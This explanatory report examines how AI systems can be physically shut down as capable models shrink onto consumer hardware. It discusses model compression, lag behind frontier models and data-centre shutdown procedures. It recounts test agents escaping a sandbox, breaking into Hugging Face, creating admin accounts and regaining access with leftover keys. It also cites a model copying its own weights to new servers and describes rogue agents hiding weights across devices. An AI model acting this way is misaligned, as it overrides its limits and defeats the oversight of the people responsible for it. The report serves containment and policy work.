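# Physical shutdown of AI systems as capable models move to small hardware

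## What physical shutdown measures act on

Physical shutdown of an AI system means stopping it by cutting electricity to the machines it runs on, disabling their chips, or damaging their electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Writers on AI risk usually describe these measures as last resorts, for when people can no longer control a system through its software. Almost everyone asks early on whether we can just turn off a computer that misbehaves, a question that Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) compares to the oldest advice in tech support.

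The target of a physical shutdown depends on where the model is. Suppose a company trains a model and runs it only in its own data centres, and customers send it text and get text back over the internet. Anyone who wants to stop the model has a short list of addresses, staff who know where the breakers are, and a company that answers to a government. Now suppose the company publishes the same model as a file, and several thousand people download it to their personal computers. Nobody has a list of those addresses, and turning off one computer does nothing to the others. The first case is slightly simplified, since Vox notes that today's commercial models already run across several data centres at once.

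### The file and the process

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. The whole set, stored as a file, is called the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two simple processing units. These units are arranged in layers that transform an input step by step into an output. Anyone who has the numbers and ordinary software for multiplying them can run the model.

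Training finds the model's numbers. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the numbers to reduce the model's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that the main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is the use of the finished model, when input passes through the numbers without changing them.

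A trained model can run on far less hardware than it took to train. Training has to get through an enormous dataset in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work over as many chips as they can afford. A single running copy needs enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to be useful. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, further reduces the memory needed. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the option of restraining AI, puts the number of graphics processors (GPUs) at 10,000 or 100,000 to train a frontier model and only a few to run it.

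Although a few GPUs can run one copy of a model, a large data centre can run thousands in parallel. Newer "reasoning" models also give better answers when they compute for longer before replying, so more hardware can still improve a model's performance after training. Barnett acknowledges that if a model became dangerous only with a great deal of inference, the danger might be confined to large clusters that authorities can watch. Cutting power to large sites could therefore reduce how much work a system does per day, even if copies survive elsewhere.

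Switching off a machine ends the running process and clears the chips' working memory. The model file stays on the disk, and someone can load it again when the power returns. An AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools and a memory so that it can pursue a goal over many steps, may lose its place in a task, though it may not if its notes are also on the disk.

Destroying a disk removes only one copy of a model's weights. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, at about 1 terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive from an electronics shop. Unpublished models also exist in several copies, because ordinary training runs many instances of the weights on different hardware and saves checkpoints. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a suspicious rival, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

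### Who is keeping the machine on

Physical shutdown measures are meant for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use this term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A rogue AI is a system responsible for such a scenario. A chatbot that threatens its user does not qualify, nor does an agent that deletes the wrong folder. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, which were improving but still too weak to cause such a scenario. They cite at least one laboratory study in which a model, when it had the chance, copied code and weights that researchers had presented to it as its own to new servers. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think the severe scenarios are implausible,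 while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

A model that doesn't resist shutdown can be just as hard to stop as one that does, because people may want to keep it running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a deliberate human decision to release a highly agentic system as one route to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that possible motives for directing a system against human control include malice, a belief that less human control would be good, and emotional attachment to the system, though they are unsure how common such motives are. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that harm through human misuse can begin with a system working exactly as its makers intended.

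Shutting down a system that resists is a different problem from getting owners to shut down their copies. A resisting system could adapt to each measure and copy itself before anyone raised an alarm. Owners spread copies by downloading them, mostly without a plan, and many would comply if asked. Court orders and public appeals can work only on people, and even if 95% of 10,000 owners agreed to a request, 500 computers would remain. Both problems can also occur together if a resisting system finds people willing to shelter it.

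### The four steps of a shutdown

Whoever or whatever is on the other side, a physical shutdown has to get through the same four steps:

1. Locate the hardware.
2. Have the power to reach it, whether by law, by force or by a remote command.
3. Disable it before a person or the system itself makes copies elsewhere.
4. Keep it from being restarted.

Failure at any one of them can undo success at the rest.

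*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats locating hardware as a precondition for inspecting it or shutting it down. This currently favours authorities because, according to Barnett, most AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres. Barnett also warns that even when authorities monitor a large share of chips, the number left unmonitored can still be dangerous. This warning matters more for inference than for training, because a hidden copy of a model needs only a handful of unmonitored chips, whereas a hidden training run needs a great many working together.

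The second step depends mostly on who controls the power. A data-centre operator can disconnect the main and backup supplies, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists power draw and perhaps thermal imaging as ways for outsiders to confirm it. Nothing comparable exists for equipment in homes. Barnett and colleagues rate the technical readiness of monitoring or restricting data-centre chips as "high", meaning there are no technological hurdles. They rate the same controls on consumer computers as "low", meaning that even working prototypes are missing. They hope that consumer computers could stay exempt from these controls, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

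Disabling hardware can contain a model only if it happens before the model is copied elsewhere, and larger files take longer to copy. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second, and about thirteen minutes at ten gigabits. A small model of 5 gigabytes takes less than a minute on the slower connection. A government that needs a day to authorise a shutdown would act too late in all of these cases, unless someone had already cut the outside connections or the copying never began.

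The fourth step seems trivial when the system is in a single guarded building. It becomes the hardest of the four once many people have the file, because any surviving copy will run on any adequate replacement machine. The table shows how each step changes as the hardware gets smaller.

| Hardware | Locate | Reach | Disable before copying | Keep from restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Large site, heavy power draw, known owner | One operator to instruct | Staff can cut outside links and power together | Guards and inspectors at one place |
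| Office server | Purchase records at best; from the street, an ordinary office | Owner's consent or a warrant, site by site | Depends on surprise; backups often sit elsewhere | Seize the machine and trace its backups |
| Personal computer | No register of which ones hold a model | Private homes under many legal systems | Owner can fill a spare drive in minutes | Owner can buy another computer |
| Phone | Operators can find a connected phone but not see which files it holds | A battery carries it through a power cut; the maker's update channel is one remote route | A small file copies quickly to other devices | Owner can restore from a backup |
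| Embedded device | Owner may not know that it contains a model | Sits inside another machine, often unattended | Many identical units carry the same file | Often starts by itself when power returns |

The move from data centres to office servers matters more than the difference in size suggests, because if a few GPUs can run a frontier model, a company or university department can host one in its own server room. Barnett thinks it very likely that if anyone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, it could run on a cluster too small to be covered by the monitoring regime he proposes. Governments would then have to track small clusters as well, and he thinks the cost might be prohibitive.

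Personal computers, phones and embedded devices are even harder to find and reach, but they have less memory and so hold smaller models, which for now are generally less capable. How reassuring this is depends on what small models can do.

### Containment and eradication

Containment means stopping a system from acting or spreading further. Eradication means removing or disabling every copy that a person or program could restart. A regional blackout might contain a rogue AI in that region until power returned, without eradicating any copies.

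*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment from threat neutralisation. Containment acts on what a system needs to operate, such as computing, networks and electricity, and the system may survive it in a dormant or confined state. Gruetzemacher argues that the threat must therefore be neutralised before anyone relaxes the containment measures. Otherwise, conditions return to what they were before containment, and the system may come back having learned from its first attempt. To be sure that it doesn't, responders could leave some of the measures in place indefinitely or replace the computers and networks altogether. He doubts that any society would go that far unless the damage were already close to existential.

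If a model has never left one company's data centres, the two goals nearly coincide. The company can stop the machines and wipe the disks, though it is still difficult to prove that no copy got out. The goals differ much more once the weights are published, because nobody can recall all existing copies of a released model, as Bengio and colleagues say. Websites that host the model can take it down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but a motivated person can get a copy from someone who kept one.

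Containment can still be worthwhile in that case. A model file does no harm while nobody runs it, and a model that survives on a few hundred scattered computers has far less computing power than it had in a data centre. An hour without power is an inconvenience for most people, but months without it would do damage on the scale of the emergency and still leave the copies on disk intact.

### Miniaturisation and distribution

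Two technical changes let AI run outside data centres, and discussions of shutdown often conflate them. Miniaturisation fits a whole model on one small device, while distribution splits a model that is too large for any one device across many. Bengio and colleagues describe distributed computing as dividing the work of training or inference among processors, servers or data centres, and they say it has helped reduce many AI projects' dependence on large central sites.

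Shutdown measures affect a small model on one machine differently from a large model split across many. A laptop that holds a complete small model needs no other machine and no network connection, so finding it stops only that laptop. If twenty computers each hold a twentieth of a large model and pass intermediate results along a chain, the whole model halts when the network fails or when one computer drops out and no spare holds its part. Over home internet connections, it runs slowly even when nothing fails. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue system that stores its weights in pieces on consumer devices and reassembles itself after a crisis, though he concedes that the computation and the delays might be excessive. Storing the pieces requires much less powerful devices than running them, so a model could remain stored through a shutdown on machines too weak to run it at a useful speed.

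A thousand copies of a small model can do a thousand jobs at once, but they are not equivalent to one large model, because each copy keeps the limits of its size. Gruetzemacher has a category for such populations, which consist of modestly capable, self-replicating agents spread over cloud servers and consumer devices. Although no single agent is sophisticated, he expects them to be difficult to eradicate because they are widespread and keep replicating.

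## How small a capable AI model can become

The first limit on running a model on a small device is the memory that its weights take up, which follows from a short rule:

*bytes of weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

A model with 32 billion (32B) parameters takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for published weights, and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. It also needs memory for its context, the text it has read and written so far. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and store intermediate results for each token so they don't have to reprocess the whole context before writing the next one. The amount stored depends on the model's design. A 32B model with 64 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes per number, uses about 0.26 megabytes per token, so a context of 32,000 tokens adds roughly 8 gigabytes.

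Speed has a separate limit. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch from memory all the weights that it uses. The fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives a ceiling:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token*

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, limits how fast a model can generate a single stream of text. Data centres fetch the weights once and use them for many customers' requests at the same time, so they get far more total output from the same memory than a person running one conversation at home.

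Here is what the two rules give for a large, a medium and a small model at 4 bits per parameter.

| Model | Weights | Read per token | Hardware that could hold it | Speed ceiling | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05T parameters, 49B active per token | 525 GB | 24.5 GB | Seventeen 32 GB gaming cards, or a data-centre server | 73 tokens/s | Up to about 10 kW |
| 32B, all active | 16 GB | 16 GB | One gaming card | 112 tokens/s | About 0.5 kW |
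| 4B, all active | 2 GB | 2 GB | A recent phone | 30 tokens/s | A few watts |

The first two speeds are based on the top bandwidth of the RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, which *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists as 1.8 terabytes per second. The same paper lists such cards at about $2,000 and an H100, a data-centre chip, at $25,000 or more. The phone's speed is based on a bandwidth of 60 gigabytes per second. That bandwidth and the power draws are round numbers for current hardware. Real speeds are lower than these calculated maximums.

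A machine can still run a model too big for its fast memory, but very slowly. Suppose someone keeps the 525-gigabyte file on a solid-state drive that delivers 7 gigabytes per second and reads in only the weights each token needs. Each token then takes 3.5 seconds, and a thousand-word answer takes more than an hour. That is too slow for conversation, but perhaps not for a program that can work unattended for weeks.

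### How developers shrink a model

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few levels, sixteen of them at 4 bits. Using the same sixteen values for every weight would ruin the model, so the usual methods divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. The scales add about half a bit per weight, so a 4-bit file for a 32B model is closer to 18 gigabytes than 16. That still leaves room on an RTX 5090 for a context of about 50,000 tokens. Nvidia's newest gaming cards can also calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. Most of the saving from quantisation has already happened, because going from 16 bits to 4 cut files to a quarter of their size, and going down to 1 bit could at best do the same again, with much more damage to the model.

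Distillation trains a small model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher), which may include the teacher's full worked solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published scores that show the effect alongside *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model of the same size that scored 62%. DeepSeek had made it by training a Qwen model on the output of its own much larger reasoning model. Like its teacher, the student writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so some of the gain comes from taking more time on each question.

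A third technique, the mixture-of-experts design, reduces how much of the model the machine has to read for each token, but not how much it has to store. Such a model divides most of its weights into many blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The 1.05T model in the table uses 49B parameters per token, but the next token may need different experts, so the machine has to store all 525 gigabytes. The unused experts also matter for what the model can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared 41 open mixture-of-experts models on factual questions and found that total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameter count explained 41%.

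This design suits ordinary computers, which tend to have plenty of slow memory. A Qwen3 model in Epoch AI's data has 31B parameters, of which about 3B are active for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 15 to 16 gigabytes, like the 32B model in the table, but the computer reads only 1.5 gigabytes per token. A laptop with no graphics card and memory that delivers 100 gigabytes per second could run it at up to 65 tokens per second.

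### The Densing Law

All of this shrinks or speeds up a model that exists. The bigger change over time comes from new models that do as well as older ones with fewer parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast this happens. Their unit is capability density, which compares a model with a reference family:

*density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters*

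A model's effective parameter count is the size a reference model would need to match its score. If a 4B model scores as well as a 12B reference model would, its density is 12B divided by 4B, or 3.

To find the effective parameter count, Xiao and colleagues first trained six small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on varying amounts of the same data. They fitted a curve for how loss falls as model size and data increase, where loss is higher when a model gives the correct answers a lower probability. Models this small mostly score near chance on real exams, so the team used stronger existing models to fit a second curve relating loss to exam scores. This curve is S-shaped because scores start at the level of guessing and flatten out near the top. The team then used both curves in reverse to convert a model's score into a loss and that loss into a parameter count,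 assuming the reference model had trained on 1 trillion tokens.

They applied the method to 29 open models, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The logarithm of the highest density at each date rose roughly linearly, by 0.0073 per day (R² of 0.91). The highest density therefore doubled about every 95 days, which they give as 3.3 months in their summary, and Li cites a later estimate of 3.5 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with 35% of the parameters.

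Compressing a large model usually didn't make it denser. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with their originals (pruning removes the weights that seem least important). Only one, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than its original. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the others too briefly after compressing them. Their study covers only base models, which haven't yet been trained to reason or follow instructions, so it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's gain from distilled reasoning.

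At a doubling time of 3.3 to 3.5 months, a model as good as today's 525-gigabyte one might fit in 16 gigabytes in about 17 months. That is a reduction of about 33 times, or five halvings. Fitting it in the phone's 2 gigabytes would take eight halvings, or a little over two years.

This arithmetic assumes that a trend fitted to models from 2023 and 2024 continues. Five years at the same rate would fit the abilities of the 1.05T model into about 3.5 million parameters, fewer than in the smallest reference model that Xiao and colleagues trained. The trend must slow before then, but nobody knows when. Xiao and colleagues expect it to last "for a considerable period", because so much investment drives it.

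Prices offer a rough check on how fast models are shrinking. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses a large dataset of benchmark costs and finds that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold per year for frontier models. If density doubles every 3.3 months, smaller models alone would cut the price twelvefold per year. The measured drop also reflects better hardware and market competition, so models were probably shrinking more slowly than the Densing Law implies, at least in the range that customers pay for. At the pace of the price drop, a 33-fold reduction takes 18 to 26 months.

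The wait could be shorter, because the calculation assumes the large model is as dense as the best small ones, and large models often aren't. Llama-3.1-405B was among the strongest open models of 2024 but not the densest, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to developers being unable to afford the ideal amount of training at that size. A small model needs less improvement to match a large model that uses many of its parameters inefficiently.

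Better hardware has little effect on any of these dates. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. Including this shortens the doubling time only from 95 days, from density growth alone, to 88. Most of the improvement therefore comes from better models, which people can download to devices they already own.

### Facts take up space

The five benchmarks behind the Densing Law mix reasoning with recall. Li, of the company Pine AI, argues that only reasoning can be compressed into a smaller model. A model can learn a general method for solving equations, but it can't deduce the year a particular bridge opened. It has to store the year, which takes a minimum number of bits however the developer trains it. Li cites earlier experiments that measured the capacity of language models at 2 to 3.6 bits of fact per parameter. At that rate, a 32B model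 can hold between 8 and 14 gigabytes of facts and a 4B model less than 2. The measurements also suggest a limit to quantisation, because a model that holds 3.6 bits of fact per parameter must lose some of them if its file has only 2 bits for each parameter.

Li tested the idea with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some ask for the founding year of a museum or sports club. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. Among 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then compared newer and older models of a given size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If factual recall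 had followed the Densing Law, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month, or 15 a year.

In Li's comparison of 30 open models, scores on GPQA Diamond, an exam that depends more on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at constant size. But scores on SimpleQA, a test of plain factual recall, rose by 0.03 points a month, although only ten models had published SimpleQA scores.

The study may slightly underestimate progress. Li's scoring gives no credit when a model declines to answer, and some recent models decline more often. If the newer open models in the sample do this, their scores may understate their knowledge. Li also tested questions on six models of increasing size and removed those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, reasoning that such questions are probably ambiguous. This favours questions on which larger models do better. Neither problem looks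 big enough to hide a gain of 15 points a year, since the upper end of Li's confidence interval is about 4.

Models that fit on small devices therefore have uneven abilities. Li's fitted line implies that a 1.05T model answers about 72% of the questions, a 32B model 48% and a 4B model 34%. If small models keep improving at reasoning but not at recall, the 16-gigabyte model of early 2028 might match today's 525-gigabyte model at mathematics but still recall facts about far fewer chemicals, software packages or people. How much this would limit a dangerous system depends on the task. Finding a flaw in a program whose source code it can read takes less stored knowledge than synthesising an unusual compound.

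A small model with a web browser can look up facts, such as when a museum opened, instead of storing them. Li cites research in which models fail on obscure facts from memory but succeed once they can search for them. The limit on stored facts may therefore not matter much for a model on a connected computer.

An offline device has to store its reference library locally. Tens of gigabytes of text fit on any laptop and many phones, but someone must choose the texts in advance, and the library contains nothing newer than the day it was copied. Retrieved text also uses working memory. At 0.26 megabytes per token, 5,000 tokens take up about 1.3 gigabytes when the 32B model is running, and the model needs time to read them. A model also has to know roughly what it is missing before it can search for it. A novice may never think to look up a component that an expert with the same library would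 check because they remember its history of failing.

### How far small models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one gaming graphics card matched scores that the best models anywhere had first reached 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had reached in December 2024.

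This is quicker than the 17 months from the Densing Law. The leading models of 2024 may have been less dense than the best small ones, as the Llama example suggests, or the small models may have been better at exams than at other tasks. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the gap in real use may be somewhat longer.

Its data include Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, a model small enough for a phone. In August 2025 it scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam covering many academic subjects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77% and Hunyuan scored 52%, about the same as Claude 2.1 in November 2023. The phone-sized model was ten months behind on GPQA Diamond and 21 months behind on MMLU-Pro. Li's argument about facts could explain part of this difference, and so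 could tuning for GPQA Diamond.

The lag in 2026 can be estimated from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A February 2026 version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 144.9. It has 35B parameters, of which 3B are active, and its weights take up about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits. The leading score on the index was 144.6 in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. That would be a lag of 11 months, so the gap had apparently not narrowed since the year before. The estimate is loose, because the index puts the Qwen model anywhere from 141 to 151, which corresponds to a lag of between about 14 and three months. Epoch AI also scored a version hosted by Alibaba, and a 4-bit copy on a home computer might do a little worse.

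The investor Tunguz wrote that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matches OpenAI's GPT-4o, and put the reduction in size at 450-fold over 23 months. That figure relies on an estimate, because OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4o. The performance comparison uses scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that strong models now solve almost completely. A model can match GPT-4o on these exercises without matching it on other tasks, and a model of about 4B parameters would almost certainly score well below GPT-4o on Li's questions.

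### Open models of any size

The most capable open-weight models are too large for a gaming card, but anyone with a suitable server can run them and other developers can distil them, so how far they trail closed models also matters. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

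On cyber tasks the lag was similar or longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open models from early and mid-2025. CAISI, the equivalent body in the United States, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks, but called it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". In October 2026 Epoch AI put the next version, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier on its cyber index. The gap may therefore have stopped narrowing, although AISI and Epoch AI use different tests. Epoch AI also found a lag of about 7 months on visual reasoning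 about furniture assembly.

When the frontier is moving fast, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable than the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The frontier had moved again by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's index.

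### Longer tasks

An AI system must carry out long sequences of steps to keep itself running or break into other machines, and exam scores are weak evidence that it can. Epoch AI's comparison of models that run on gaming cards mostly uses exam questions and people's votes on single answers.

The closest evidence comes from AISI's work on large open models. AISI uses short tasks that each test one skill, and longer ones, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to attack a simulated company network from start to finish without help. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from 4 months earlier, and on this range it got as far as a model released almost 7 months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 7-month-old model that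 had not led the field in cyber ability even when new.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders, so real networks would probably be harder to attack. Still, if models with hundreds of billions of parameters fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones, a 32B model could easily be further behind than its exam scores suggest.

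Two models that look almost equal on single questions can perform very differently on a long task, partly because each step is another chance to fail. If a model has a 99% chance of completing each step and can't recover from failure, it gets through 32 steps 72% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 19%, and at 90% it is 3%. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so the true difference is smaller.

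Small hardware also makes long tasks slow. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run on the range. A gaming card that writes 112 tokens per second would need ten days to write that many, and a phone at 30 per second would need more than five weeks. These figures overstate the delay because many of the tokens an agent uses are ones it reads, and a processor can read tokens in large batches. Running several agents in parallel would speed up the work, but their contexts would quickly fill the card's memory.

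In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Even if a small device could run a model as capable as the best of late 2026, that model would still fall short of a competent researcher on such tasks. This is less reassuring for cyberattacks, where an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

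### When a fixed ability fits

If small hardware stays a year behind the frontier, its owners will never run the best current model, but they will get each ability about a year after it first appears. The second point matters more for physical shutdown, because a model that can copy itself and hide from its pursuers can still do harm even if a data centre has a better model, unless the better model is used for defence.

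To estimate when an ability will reach small hardware, take the date it first appears at the frontier and add the time it takes to shrink. Epoch AI's exam comparison puts the shrinking time at 6 to 12 months for a gaming card. A second estimate starts from large open models. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk on running AI on one's own hardware, forecast that one RTX 5090 would offer the abilities of GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months from the middle of 2026, or around the end of 2027. On AISI's long cyber range, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. If Osman is right, that level of ability will have taken a little over two years to get from a leading company's data centre to a single gaming card. His forecast agrees with the 17 months from the Densing Law, but both extrapolate recent progress and could be wrong for the same reason.

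These estimates matter most for abilities that appeared after GLM-5.2's counterparts. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. If open models take 4 to 7 months to catch up and shrinking them takes another 18, the same ability would run on a gaming card in the first half of 2028. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, so the date could be much later. Under the exam-based estimate, it could be as early as the end of 2026.

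Some serious abilities have reached open models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This is well short of loss of control, but anyone with enough hardware can now do it, and each gain in density reduces the hardware required.

No one knows the score at which a model becomes capable of permanently escaping human control, so these calculations give a lag but not the date when the danger would arrive. A pause in frontier development would postpone abilities that don't exist yet. It would have much less effect on when existing abilities fit on a gaming card, because developers could keep improving small models, using current frontier models to train them. The lag would therefore shrink during a pause.

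## Switching off data centres and AI chips

Someone can stop a model in a data centre by cancelling its jobs, cutting the power or disabling the chips. Different people control different parts of the system, and the order in which they act matters.

### Shutting down a site

An AI developer often rents its computers from a cloud company, which may lease the building from someone else. In that case, the developer controls the model, the cloud company controls the machines, and the building's operator controls the breakers. The first person to notice a problem may be an engineer on call at night who has no authority to halt an expensive experiment. A company that hasn't decided in advance who can order a shutdown will lose time working it out.

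The least disruptive way to stop a model is through the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. Schedulers usually restart failed jobs, so if staff kill the model's process on one machine, the scheduler may start it on another within seconds. Staff therefore have to delete the job itself and block new jobs from loading the same model. If the model is acting as an agent, they should cut its outside connections first, so that it can't send anything out while they look for its jobs.

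Then they revoke its credentials, the passwords and keys that let a program use other systems. Credentials keep working after the process that collected them stops, so another copy or a different model could use them later.

Cutting the power works even when staff no longer trust the scheduler. But a data centre has batteries that last for minutes and generators with fuel for a day or more, and some new sites generate their own electricity all the time. If a utility disconnects the site from the grid, the generators start. To cut all power, staff have to stop the generators from starting, open the breakers on the grid supply and disconnect the batteries. Many computer rooms have an emergency button, meant for fires and electric shocks, that disconnects the computers from all of these sources at once.

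Investigators may want to copy the machines' working memory before anyone cuts the power. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and operating records. That is sensible for an investigation, but even a company that fully obeyed the order would contain the model without destroying it.

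Large services also run at several sites and automatically send customers' requests to whichever sites respond. When one site goes offline, the others take over its traffic and may start extra copies of the model to handle it. This process, called failover, protects customers during ordinary faults. In a shutdown, it moves the model to another building, so the developer has to withdraw the model everywhere before anyone cuts the power at one site. Failover to an older, trusted model is still useful, and the bill lists it among the measures that regulators should consider.

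The main reason to cancel a model's jobs rather than cut power to the whole data centre is that other customers use the same site. Suppose a site has 50,000 chips and the model uses 2,000 of them. Cancelling its jobs affects 4% of the chips. Opening the main breaker also shuts down the other 96%, which might be running a hospital's records system or a bank's fraud checks. The bill would require officials writing the rules to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

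Outsiders can partly verify a shutdown from the site's electricity meter. If a site's draw falls from 100 megawatts to 2, it can't be serving millions of people. But a server running one copy of a large model draws about 10 kilowatts, which is only 0.5% of the remaining power and hard to distinguish from the draw of fans and lights. To confirm that no copy is running, inspectors would need access to the machines or to job records, which the company itself produces. A complete power cut is easier to verify because inspectors can check that the meter reads zero and the generators are cold.

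### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI had to carry out the software part of this procedure. It was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when agents, driven mainly by an unreleased research model, escaped the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, but the date Hugging Face cut the agents' access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

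| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, and Hugging Face cuts their access on the 13th |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and takes its first containment measures |
| 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all jobs using the model's family and locked down the weights |
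| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family and shuts it down |

The first containment measures came twelve days after the agents first gained internet access but only one day after the alert, so most of the delay was in noticing the problem. There had been earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity, and responders traced it to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI had the technical means to stop the tests for good both times, but the people deciding didn't yet understand how serious the activity was.

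The clean-up involved more than stopping processes. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 file stores that they had used to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model had found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI found the last version of the model ten days after the alert. The company describes it as a "low-traffic checkpoint", a saved version that few people were using. If a company can overlook one of its own models for that long during an emergency, outsiders should check its claims to have shut a model down.

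OpenAI has since set a deadline for responders. Its monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test kept running because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. According to its August report, OpenAI was still building tools to halt tests across the company and a system to stop them automatically if nobody answered the alert.

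If the monitors had worked, an hour from detection to pause would have been fast enough in July. The agents needed almost 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. The agents averaged about 150 actions an hour.

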